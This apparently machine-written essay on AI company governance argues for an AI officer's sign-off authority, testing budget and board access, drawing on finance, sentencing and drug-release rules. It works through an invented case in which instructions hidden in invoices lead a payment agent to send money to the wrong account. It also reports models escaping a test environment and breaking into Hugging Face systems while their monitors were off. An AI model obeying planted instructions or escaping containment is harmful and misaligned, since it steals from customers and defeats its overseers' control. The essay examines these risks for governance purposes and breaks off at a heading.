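# The authority, budget and reporting line of a company AI officer who can withhold a product launch

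## The launch decision and the officer who reviews it

An AI officer is an employee who judges whether an AI product is safe enough to release. Job titles vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer), and some companies give the work to a small group. Most of the officer's colleagues want the release, and some of them may control the officer's funds, pay or job, so even a sound judgement can easily have no effect. The judgement would be more likely to affect the decision if the officer had authority to withhold approval, money to run their own tests, and a reporting line to the board of directors that bypasses the people whose product is under review.

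### From build to launch

A launch is any step that puts a model or an AI product, or a material change to one, into use. Companies differ on whether use by their own staff counts as a launch. A product team builds the product, the company tests it, someone reviews the results, and someone decides whether to launch. The product team includes the executive it reports to, because the company also judges that executive on the release.

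In practice the stages overlap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample safety framework, a policy that sets out the tests and safeguards an AI company requires before it releases a model. The imaginary developer in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) runs light tests throughout development: at every doubling of effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), after each later phase of training, before new teams get access, and before the model runs significant internal operations. It carries out a full assessment before the model goes on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. METR offers the text as an illustration and does not recommend it as it stands. Under this timetable, an officer who first hears of a product in launch week has missed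 most of the tests, which took place when the design was easier to change.

OpenAI's procedure is a real example of the later stages. Staff report separately on the test results and on how well the safeguards work. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, estimates the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the decision belongs to the company's leadership, who can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

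In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) places ultimate responsibility for managing AI risk with the executive in charge of product development or research, such as the chief technology officer. This makes sense because these executives can change the product, but the company's incentives are a problem. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto (2015), who wrote that when people who take risks at financial institutions have had to choose between more profit and less risk, their incentives have historically favoured profit.

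That evidence comes from finance, and Schuett adds no figures on pay at AI companies, but the mechanism probably applies there too. A delay has a definite, immediate effect on the product team, perhaps a missed target or an angry customer. The harm from a bad release is uncertain, may come months later, and may fall mostly on people outside the company. A product team does suffer when a release goes visibly wrong, so its judgement is probably most reliable about quick, obvious failures and least reliable about rare or slow ones. Even a careful team may therefore decide borderline cases in favour of shipping.

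### Neighbouring roles

In one common use of the title, a chief AI officer is responsible for getting AI adopted across the company, and succeeds when more AI is in use sooner. Some companies also ask this officer to police releases, which gives one person two conflicting jobs.

A launch can go ahead against an ethics adviser's opinion or without one, whereas the AI officer has to reach a judgement on each launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group falls between the two roles: it has a fixed place in the process, as an AI officer would, but it only recommends. It makes sense to treat such a group as doing the AI officer's job with weak authority. A definition that required the power to block a launch would exclude every weak version of the role, and those are the ones that need examining.

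External auditors work for another organisation, so they are more independent of the product team than any employee. But Schuett notes that they may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them, and that an audit typically captures a single moment. Schuett advises using external audit to supplement internal checks. An auditor can tell the board that the company's launch reviews are poor, but someone still has to review each product before it launches.

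A board committee may hold more power than any officer. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI's board formed in May 2024 oversees major model releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But directors do not run tests. Non-executive directors work part-time and, as Schuett points out, depend heavily on what the executives tell them. A committee with this power will delay a release only if somebody gives it a reason, and the AI officer is well placed to provide one.

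### Three lines of defence

Schuett's article borrows the three lines of defence, a scheme used in banking and other industries to divide the work of managing risk inside a company. The first line is the people who provide the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second line gives them expert help, and monitors and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. The first two lines are part of management, while internal audit has to stay independent of it.

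The scheme became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. AI companies were slower to adopt it. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the medium-sized research labs had done so.

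European guidance has since moved AI developers in that direction. Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the final version dates from 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its part on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains a template that divides responsibility among the three lines and a board above them, though it does not use the name "three lines". A board committee or similar independent body oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risks. Another executive, for example a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the arrangement works.

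The AI officer belongs in the second line. In the first line, the officer would be reviewing a product whose success they were also responsible for. The third line is internal audit, which has to check whether launch reviews are any good, and the officer could not credibly audit their own approvals.

Schuett counts a company's legal and compliance team as second line if it has no decision power and only supports the product side, but the team can be part of the first line if it is actually responsible for ensuring compliance. This complicates where to place an AI officer who has a veto, meaning the power to stop a launch by refusing sign-off (a recorded approval without which the launch may not go ahead). A veto is decision power, so on a strict reading it would put the officer in the first line, next to the people under review.

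The strict reading seems wrong for this case because an officer with a veto can refuse a launch but cannot order one, and does not run the product. The EU chapter draws the same boundary. It bars the monitoring executive from also being responsible for activities such as research and product development, but does not require the executive to be powerless. The Basel Committee's rule on risk management, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), likewise makes the risk function a key component of the second line and calls for it to have authority to oversee risk-taking across the bank.

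Schuett collects critics' accounts of how the second line fails in the three lines of defence model, and an AI officer could fail in the same ways. Arndorfer and Minto found that second-line staff were too close to the profit-seekers, drifted towards their attitudes, and often lacked the skill to challenge them. Zhivitskaya observed that second-line staff may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Davies and Zhivitskaya warn of false comfort, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett thinks better implementation can address much of this criticism, but found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk.

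### Resources, authority and access

American sentencing rules contained a remedy for these troubles well before anyone applied the three lines to AI. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, a federal judicial agency, writes the guidelines that federal courts consult when they sentence offenders, including companies. A convicted company can receive a lower fine if it had an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime at the time of the offence. For the programme to count as effective, section 8B2.1(b)(2)(C) of the Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) requires the company to give whoever runs it from day to day "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access to the governing authority" or to an appropriate subgroup of it. The governing authority is the board of directors or, if there is none, the organisation's highest governing body.

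The wording took effect on 1 November 2004, through Amendment 673. The older text, a note in the commentary, had asked for a senior person with overall responsibility for compliance but did not specify what the person doing the daily work should have. The U.S. Sentencing Commission said it made the change in response to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, in which Congress told it to ensure that the guidelines were sufficient to deter and punish corporate misconduct. It also said that the three entitlements go to the person with operational responsibility "no matter the level". A mid-ranking compliance manager is therefore as entitled to reach the board as a senior executive. The sentence was still in the November 2025 manual. In April 2026 the Commission published *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which were to take effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress blocked them. None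 of the seven headings refers to compliance programmes.

The formula needs some changes to fit an AI officer. It concerns crime, and a company can launch an unsafe AI product without committing one. The Commission also leaves "adequate" and "appropriate" open, though it defines the governing authority and notes that a large organisation should generally devote more resources than a small one, which may use its existing staff. The section does not give a compliance officer the power to stop a product, so people who ask that an AI officer be able to withhold sign-off are giving "appropriate authority" a much stronger meaning than the Commission did.

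It is hard to tell from sentencing data how well the formula has worked. An effective programme takes three points off a company's culpability score, one of the numbers that determine the fine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) found that only 11 of 4,946 organisations had received this reduction since fiscal year 1992, and that 89.6 per cent of offenders had no programme at all. This could be because courts rarely find a programme good enough, or because companies with good programmes are rarely sentenced, in which case the low count would be a sign of success. The guidelines do provide a considered list of what a reviewing officer needs, and it matches the criticisms of the second line fairly closely. Resources address missing skill and selective information, authority addresses confusion over who is in charge, and access to the board addresses closeness to the people under review.

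### A launch due on Friday

An invented case can help test the three conditions. It is Wednesday, and a company that sells bookkeeping software to small businesses is due to release an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, on Friday. The agent works inside customers' accounts, reading and paying incoming invoices.

One test result is unresolved. Testers hid instructions in the text of some invoices, telling the agent to send the money to a different bank account, and the agent obeyed in three of 400 trials. The product team then changed the agent, saw no failures in 100 new trials, and considers the matter closed.

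The AI officer does not think 100 clean trials are enough to show that the fix works. If the change did nothing and the agent still fails in 3 trials out of 400, or 0.75 per cent, the chance of 100 clean trials in a row is 0.9925 to the power of 100, or about 47 per cent. With 400 trials, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The officer wants to run 400 trials on invoices that the product team has never seen, in case the fix works only on the old ones. This would take until next Wednesday.

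The head of product, whose bonus depends on a release this quarter, wants to launch on Friday, the date the company has announced. The head of product also sincerely believes that the fix works, and points out that engineers can switch the agent off within minutes if anything goes wrong. The officer replies that a payment to a thief may be gone by then. The sales director has promised the agent to the company's largest customer and wants no more discussion.

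The chief executive, who has heard only that testing is nearly finished, wants to launch on time without any money being stolen and would like the officer and the head of product to settle the launch decision between them. The customers want their bills paid to the right people and do not know this is in doubt. The board next meets in three weeks, and none of its members has heard of the test.

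## Authority: what it takes to withhold sign-off

Whether the bookkeeping agent launches on Friday depends on what the company's rules allow the AI officer to do about the unfinished tests. People who advise companies on AI disagree about how much power the job needs. In Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, Ryan Mangan, the founder of EfficientEther, argues that the job risks being just a mid-level title unless its holder is a senior executive with "real veto power". Brandon Purcell of the research firm Forrester asks for less. He says the person should join each project at the start and have a say in the final decision to go ahead. Both "say" and "veto" could mean several things.

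### From advice to a final veto

The weakest power is advice. The officer can write a memo, but the chief executive doesn't have to read it and can ship the agent on Friday regardless. Nobody has to consult the officer, so the chief executive may never learn about the three failed trials.

Mandatory consultation means whoever decides must hear from the officer first. The chief executive can still ship on Friday, but now knows about the failed trials and the officer's doubts about the fix. This could change the decision of someone who had heard only that testing was nearly finished. Consultation has much less effect when the person deciding already knows the facts and still wants to launch on schedule. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has roughly this much power.

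With a suspensive veto, the officer can delay a launch for a fixed period that nobody can shorten. A ten-day suspension would leave time for the 400 new trials, which end next Wednesday. When the suspension ended, the chief executive could launch regardless of the results. A three-day suspension would end on Monday, before the results were in. This power suits disputes that a short test can resolve. If the agent fails once in the 400 trials, and the officer and the chief executive disagree about whether one failure is tolerable, more time will not settle the dispute.

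Under required sign-off with override, the officer's refusal does not expire, as it would under a suspensive veto. The launch stays blocked until the officer approves it or someone more senior overrides the refusal. This power is not stronger in every respect, because a chief executive who can override alone could still ship on Friday, sooner than under a suspensive veto. But the chief executive would have to personally overrule a recorded refusal, which is harder than leaving a memo unread, and some would probably rather wait until Wednesday.

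Nobody in the company can reverse a final veto. A chief executive who wants to launch has to persuade the officer, change the product or replace the officer, so the veto is only as strong as the officer's protection from dismissal. Changing the product may be the most useful option. For example, the officer might approve a payment agent in time for the launch if it asked the customer to confirm every new bank account before paying into it. A veto may lead to this kind of compromise more often than to a cancelled launch.

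### Silence, proof and override

Suppose the product team sends its last test results at six on Thursday evening. If the officer's silence counts as approval, the launch goes ahead before the officer has read them, and the team learns that it benefits from submitting results late. If silence counts as refusal, the officer can delay a product indefinitely by not opening the file.

EU medicines law treats silence as consent at one step and as refusal at another. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a company that registers to make, import or distribute active ingredients may start work if the regulator has not announced an inspection within 60 days. The stricter rule applies at the last step before sale, when each finished batch of medicine needs a positive certificate. The directive also pauses the deadline for deciding on a manufacturing licence when the regulator asks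 for missing information. An AI company could combine these ideas by treating silence as refusal but giving the officer a fixed number of days to answer, counted from the day the test file was complete. If the officer missed the deadline, the decision would pass to whoever had the power to override the officer.

The burden of proof alone could settle the Friday dispute, because neither side has enough evidence to meet it. The changed agent has not failed once, so the officer can't show that it is dangerous, but 100 trials are too few for the product team to show that the fix works.

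Putting the burden of proof on the product team is the safer rule, but the team needs a maximum failure rate to test against. Without one, the officer can refuse forever, because no number of clean trials can prove that an agent never fails. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials in a row rule out a failure rate above about 3/*n*, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. So 100 clean trials rule out rates above about 3 per cent, and 400 rule out rates above about 0.75 per cent, which was the failure rate before the fix. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

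The head of product should clearly not be able to override the officer. The chief executive knows the whole business and can decide quickly, but may want the launch almost as much as the head of product does. A board committee is under less pressure to meet the sales target but takes longer to decide. The bookkeeping company's board next meets in three weeks, so if only the board could override the officer, every refusal would delay a launch by weeks unless a few directors could meet at a day's notice. One compromise is to let the chief executive override most refusals but leave the decision to the board when the possible harm is very large or irreversible.

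If the company requires written reasons, the chief executive has to set out the test results and explain why the extra evidence was not worth five days' delay. This is uncomfortable to write, partly because customers' lawyers may read it later. Notifying the board involves people who have not promised the agent to anyone. Directors need the notice before the launch, because by their next meeting the agent will have been paying invoices for more than two weeks.

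Both requirements could backfire. A chief executive who wants to avoid a recorded override may privately press the officer to sign. An absence of overrides could mean that everyone respects the officer's refusals or that the officer has stopped refusing. Directors would learn more from a list that also included refusals, delays and launches the officer approved with conditions.

### What counts as a launch

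A final veto is useless if the product never reaches the officer. Suppose the bookkeeping company gives its officer a final veto over "new products". The head of product could release the agent as an update to the invoice software that customers already have. The sales director could offer it to the largest customer as a pilot. Or the team could get sign-off for a version that only reads invoices, then turn on payments two weeks later by changing a setting. In each case, the agent would pay real invoices without the officer's approval. Requiring the officer's sign-off on every material change would probably protect customers better than this final veto, even if the officer could be overridden.

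Disputes about scope also happen in real companies. At OpenAI, people disagreed about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review before release.

A better definition would be based on what the system can newly do and to whom. It would cover a new group of users, access to new data or tools, a higher limit on what the system may do without a person's approval, and a different underlying model, including one that an outside supplier has changed. It would also need to count small changes together, because a team could otherwise avoid review by splitting a large change into small parts.

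If the product team decides the borderline cases, it chooses whether its own work is reviewed. It is better for the team to keep a short log of all changes and for the officer to choose which ones to examine. A software company may make hundreds of changes a week, so the officer would have to exempt whole classes of them in advance, such as corrections to spelling or layout. If the officer set the scope of review absurdly wide, the product team could appeal to whoever holds the override.

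### Three established roles

Hospitals and drug makers already employ people who can stop work or refuse to release a product, and the law describes their powers in some detail.

American hospitals that treat patients with radioactive material must have a radiation safety officer. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 10 CFR 35.24, *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, the hospital's management appoints the officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection programme. Management must put the officer's authority in writing and provide "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations and verify that corrections are made. Under *Delegation of Authority*, a form letter from Nebraska's health department,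 the hospital gives the officer power to shut down operations "when justified" and to bar employees who do not meet the requirements from using the material.

This is mainly a power to interrupt. The regulation does not require the officer to sign before each treatment, and management approves the people who may use the material, so work continues unless the officer steps in. The section contains no procedure for management to reverse a stop and no explicit ban on doing so. An AI officer could use a similar power after launch. If thieves found a new way in June to hide instructions in an invoice, the officer would need the power to have the agent switched off, because a veto on Friday's release would no longer help.

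The NRC has proposed changes to this part of its regulations in *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*. The American College of Radiology's summary of the proposal mentions no change to the safety officer's powers.

American drug makers must have a quality control unit, which has stronger powers over release. *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (21 CFR 211.22) lets the unit approve or reject finished drugs, ingredients, containers, packaging and labels. The unit has the same power over drugs that another company makes under contract, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by outsourcing. The company must also make adequate laboratory facilities available to the unit, because a right to reject gives it little real influence if it cannot test anything.

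The unit also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, so a production manager who wanted an easier test would need its approval. An AI officer without this power could formally hold a veto while the product team weakened it by lowering the standard for launch.

The regulation requires the company to put the unit's responsibilities in writing and follow the written procedures. FDAnews, a trade publication, reproduced an inspection finding about a company whose procedure left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had reviewed and approved the manufacturing and quality control records for a batch of lidocaine cream, and had released the batch without the unit's approval, even though the law gave the unit a veto.

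In the EU, the corresponding job belongs to an individual called the Qualified Person, a role that dates from a 1975 directive. Every licensed medicine manufacturer must have at least one permanently available. EU law normally requires them to have completed a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry, and to have two years' practical experience in testing medicines. The Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements, and the register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. The manufacturer must provide the facilities the job requires, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces the person unexpectedly. National authorities may suspend a Qualified Person who faces disciplinary proceedings for neglecting these duties.

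Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a guideline on good manufacturing practice, no batch should go on sale before a Qualified Person has certified it. Until then, the batch should stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, and the manufacturer should have physical or electronic safeguards against early release. The software equivalent would be a release system that cannot publish a new version until the AI officer has entered an approval. That would be more reliable than telling staff to wait for the officer's email.

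However, a licence holder with the right qualifications may serve as their own Qualified Person. The directive therefore guarantees that a competent person checks each batch, but not always that this person is independent of the business.

The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The new rules keep the Qualified Person and move the conditions for becoming one into an annex, according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade article on the political agreement behind them.

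### What the AI officer lacks

A Qualified Person compares a batch with a specification that a regulator has already approved. If the specification allows 2 per cent of an impurity and the batch contains 3 per cent, the Qualified Person refuses to release it, and the sales director can do little to change that. The regulator has also decided, before any batch comes up for release, that the medicine should be on the market.

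The AI officer usually has to decide whether a new product is acceptable without agreed pass criteria. There is no accepted failure rate for agents that pay invoices, and no complete list of the tricks a tester should try on them. Without such criteria, a refusal looks like one employee's opinion and is easier to override. The officer also has far more discretion than a Qualified Person, including the freedom to raise the standard after a product has met it.

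Examples from medicine only partly support giving AI officers a final veto. They support requiring a recorded approval before any release. But a drug maker can accept a decision that nobody may overrule partly because the person making it has little room for personal judgement. As long as AI officers have to choose their own criteria, it seems wiser to let someone independent of the product team overrule them.

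A company can reduce the problem by setting pass criteria before the tests begin. If the officer and the head of product had agreed a month ago that the agent must process 400 unseen invoices without a failure, they would now be arguing only about the date. The officer should have to approve the criteria, as the quality control unit does. The company also needs a rule for unexpected problems. Under the Commission's guideline, a Qualified Person may certify a batch despite an unexpected departure from the approved process, but only if the product still meets its registered specifications and the effect on quality, safety or efficacy is assessed as negligible. An AI company could adopt a similar test for a safety check that went wrong or finished late.

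A company can quickly switch off its software, while a drug maker has to trace and recall the packets. This is a good reason for lighter review of software where failures would be obvious and easy to repair, unlike stolen payments. That reason does not apply to a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

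### The cost of waiting

Even with clear criteria, a company has to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. Suppose a product could launch now or after four more weeks of testing and repairs. The delay would cost the company $4m and cut the chance of a serious accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. An accident would cost the company $50m and people outside it $950m. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected losses.

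| | Launch now | Launch in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 0.2% |
| Company's expected accident loss | $0.5m | $0.1m |
| Outsiders' expected accident loss | $9.5m | $1.9m |
| Cost of delay | $0 | $4m |
| Total cost to the company | $0.5m | $4.1m |
| Total cost to everyone | $10m | $6m |

The delay costs the company $4m and saves it $0.4m in expected accident losses, so the company ships. Counting everyone's losses, the delay saves $8m, so the company should wait. Even if four weeks of work removed the risk entirely, the company would save only $0.5m and would still refuse to wait. Careful, honest managers can reach this answer if they leave out losses that other people will bear.

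A company that had to fully compensate everyone it harmed would delay the launch without an officer's intervention. But victims may not be able to prove what caused their loss, and the company may not have $950m to pay them. An officer can make up for this only if the job includes counting harm to outsiders. An officer instructed to protect the company would make the same calculation as the chief executive and sign off.

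The result depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely. If the chance of an accident were half as high at both launch dates, falling from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent with the delay, the delay would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by $4m and cost $4m, so neither date would be better. The officer and the product team could honestly disagree about which estimate was right.

Waiting too long is just as easy a mistake to make. Suppose that, after the first four weeks, another four would again cost $4m and would cut the chance of an accident from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. That would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by only $1m, so the company should launch. But an officer who takes the blame for accidents and bears none of the cost of delay has a reason to wait for any reduction in risk, however small. The same reasoning would apply four weeks later, and the product might never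 come out.

Customers lose from delay too. If the product would have saved them $5m during the first four weeks, the full cost of waiting would be $9m, more than the $8m that waiting saves, so even the first delay would be a mistake. People rarely notice the benefits they missed because of a refusal, as they would an accident that followed an approval, so an officer's mistaken refusals may go uncorrected for years.

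An officer who refuses should therefore have to name the test or change that would lift the refusal, how long it would take, and roughly how much risk it would remove. In the Friday case, the officer can easily specify 400 trials on unseen invoices, finished by Wednesday. An officer who cannot name a result that would change their mind has a weak case for delay, unless the objection is to the whole idea of the product. Each year the board should review refusals as well as approvals, to see what the extra tests found.

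### Objections to a veto

It seems best for one person to sign off on a launch, after hearing from others, with a route of appeal above them. Some people object that no single employee should be able to stop a product that hundreds of others have built, since one person can be ill, mistaken or stubborn. Established roles address this in several ways. The American drug rule gives the veto to a unit. Hospitals that use several types of radioactive treatment need a radiation safety committee, which includes the safety officer, a user of each type, a nursing representative and a manager. But a committee with no named decision-maker brings back the false comfort of having several people in charge. The NRC rule also lets a qualified substitute serve as radiation safety officer for up to 60 days a year, and an AI company that can't launch without its officer's signature would need a deputy for the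 same reason. An override limits the damage from a bad refusal.

A veto may also let product teams shed responsibility. Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner warns in Computer Weekly against letting the rest of the organisation think the AI ethics officer is responsible for making the right decisions. A team might stop looking for faults and leave the officer to find them. Under European medicines guidance, the Qualified Person is responsible for whether each batch complies, while the company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the product's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. An AI company could divide responsibility in a similar way by making the head of product sign a statement that the agent is ready before the officer looks at it, and holding both to what they signed.

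Buytendijk prefers an advisory board to a steering committee, because managers who might lose control of a project will be reluctant to bring their dilemmas forward. An officer with a veto could therefore hear about fewer problems than one without. He adds that the advisory boards he has spoken to say their recommendations are almost never ignored. This suggests that advice can have real influence, but the boards were judging themselves, and they may avoid recommending anything that managers would refuse. Bola Rotibi of the research firm CCS Insight argues, by contrast, that without formal authority and consequences the role becomes "wishy-washy advisory". A company could get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting teams ask the officer for informal advice early on, while requiring them to hand over all test results before launch. Some managers would still keep quiet, but they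 would be breaking the rules if they withheld results.

The remaining objection is that a veto slows useful products. It will delay some, but the company can keep the delays short by matching the depth of review to the possible harm and by involving the officer early. If the bookkeeping company had told its officer about the failed trials as soon as they happened, the 400 extra trials might have been over before Friday. Supporters of AI governance sometimes deny that it slows companies down. Phaedra Boiniodiris of IBM Consulting compares governance to the guardrails on a racetrack, which let drivers go fast safely, and Computer Weekly mentions that companies embracing AI ethics audits report about twice the return on investment of less rigorous companies. That figure is weak evidence, because successful companies may be more likely to pay for audits.

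## Budget: tests the officer can pay for and run

American drug makers must give their quality control unit both a veto and laboratory facilities, and an AI officer likewise needs the means to run tests. If the product team always pays for the tests, it chooses what they look for, and the officer sees only those results. The officer therefore needs a protected budget for staff and tests, which the product team can neither cut nor approve item by item.

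### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical at first, and each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. A superior who finds out picks the project they prefer. A superior who doesn't find out does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, even though the subordinate proposes their own favourite, because the alternatives are to do nothing or to pick another project blindly and risk a very bad one. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior still has the formal right to decide.

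Suppose the superior learns the truth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The superior then makes an informed choice in a share *E* of cases and accepts the subordinate's proposal in a share (1 − *E*)*e*. If the superior gains *B* from their own favourite project and, on average, a fraction *α* of *B* from the subordinate's favourite, the superior's expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of investigating. The closer *α* is to 1, the less the superior loses by not investigating.

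The model fits an AI officer fairly well, because the officer has the right to decide on the launch, despite not being the head of product's boss. Suppose the product team understands its product 90 per cent of the time, and an officer with no tests learns enough to form an independent view of one launch in ten. The team's proposal then decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of launches, although the officer signs every one. If a budget for tests raises the officer's figure to six in ten, the team's share falls to 36 per cent. This assumes the team works as hard as before, but in the model subordinates investigate less when they expect their superior to investigate more. A product team might likewise test less if it knew the officer would test everything.

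The rubber-stamping result holds only when an unchecked proposal is, on average, at least as good as doing nothing, which may not be true of a dangerous product. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the projects would cause a loss, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces information that rules that project out. This resembles putting the burden of proof on the product team, and it might seem to let an officer manage without a budget.

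Relying on the team's evidence works only if it is what economists call hard information, meaning that the officer can verify it. If the team reports that its bookkeeping agent passed 100 new trials, the officer would have to repeat some of them to find out whether the invoices were too easy or somebody left out the awkward ones. Even a small budget would pay for that, and a team that expected spot checks would probably report more carefully.

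Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each and so endorses many poor projects. Urgency has a similar effect, because each day of investigation costs sales. Their paper is theoretical, and they admit that real authority is hard to measure, but anyone who has reviewed a product in launch week will probably recognize both problems.

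### What the money has to buy

Staff is usually the largest item in the budget. Three reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year have 4,800 hours in total, enough for 60 reviews of 80 hours each. If the company makes 240 material changes a year, each change gets 20 hours, and the reviewers will probably spend most of that time reading the product team's summary.

The company should also reserve computing time in advance for the officer's tests. Otherwise, if the product team controls the machines, it can put those tests at the back of the queue even when the officer has the money to run them.

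The officer needs early access to the product too, but an early version may behave differently from the one customers get. In 2025 a former OpenAI employee criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. An officer could check such a claim by repeating a few of the most important tests on the final version.

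Some tests need outsiders, such as a fraud investigator who may know invoice tricks that a software engineer wouldn't think of. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require specially prepared data, outside experts and extra training to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities. These tests are expensive, and a product team that is behind schedule has an obvious reason to skip them.

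The officer's budget should also cover containment and monitoring, because tests run without them could themselves cause an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

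The last item is calendar time before the launch date, which is often the scarcest.

### What a clean test costs

The officer can use the 3/*n* rule of thumb to estimate what evidence will cost. The 3 comes from the chance that a product with failure rate *p* has *n* clean runs in a row, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* times *p* is about 3.

In this example, each run of the bookkeeping agent costs $20, including computing time, a newly written invoice and a person to check where the money went. In the Friday case, 400 runs take a week.

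| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $20 a run | Time at 400 runs a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 400 | $8,000 | 1 week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 | 75 weeks |

More machines and people would reduce the figures in the last column. Whether the company should pay for the larger tests depends on the harm a failure could do. Suppose its customers receive 10,000 invoices with hidden instructions each year, and each theft costs $5,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, thieves would take about $50,000 a year, and at 1 in 10,000, about $5,000. Spending another $540,000 on tests to rule out a loss of $45,000 a year would be a waste. The same spending could be well worth it for an agent that could wipe out a customer's entire accounts.

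These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the testers write 3,000 invoices by changing the names on 30 originals, they have closer to 30 independent runs than 3,000. Real thieves will also keep trying new tricks until one works, so a low failure rate on known tricks is weak evidence about new ones. If the checkers miss half of all failures, the true upper bound is twice as high as the calculated one. The result applies only to the version the officer tested.

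The officer needs some money in reserve because good products can fail a test. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. With one failure, the test needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the claim that the agent's failure rate is below the limit.

Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-run test by luck. If the team can make cosmetic changes and try five times, the agent has a more than 20 per cent chance of passing at least once. The officer should therefore see every attempt, including the ones the team abandoned.

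### Time before the launch date

The 400 runs that would settle most of the Friday dispute cost only $8,000, but the head of product objects to the five days. A company can rent more computers in an afternoon, but it cannot run every step at once, because it has to find a failure before fixing it and then test the fix. Once the company has announced a date, each step also has a visible cost in delayed sales.

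Testing time at OpenAI seems to have shrunk as competition grew. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine the newest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had days for o3, then the new model. One tester called the approach reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

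All three accounts of the 2025 story rest on the same newspaper report, so they do not corroborate one another. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, since a company can reuse tests that it had to invent the first time. OpenAI likewise said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But automation does not help much with tests that depend on outside experts, and the testers complained that they lacked resources as well as time.

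By 2026 there was evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could obtain more time for testing. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He added that in many other cases its questions or requests for data before the final review had delayed a model, according to Not For Private Gain. A request for information can therefore give testers more time if the launch has to wait for the answer. How long these delays lasted is not public, so it is hard to say whether testers now get more time than in 2025. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff.

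An AI officer could be guaranteed a minimum testing period that starts when the product team hands over the version it intends to launch. A late change would restart the period for any test it might affect. If the product team finished late, that could delay the launch but would not shorten the officer's testing time.

### Software as a reviewer

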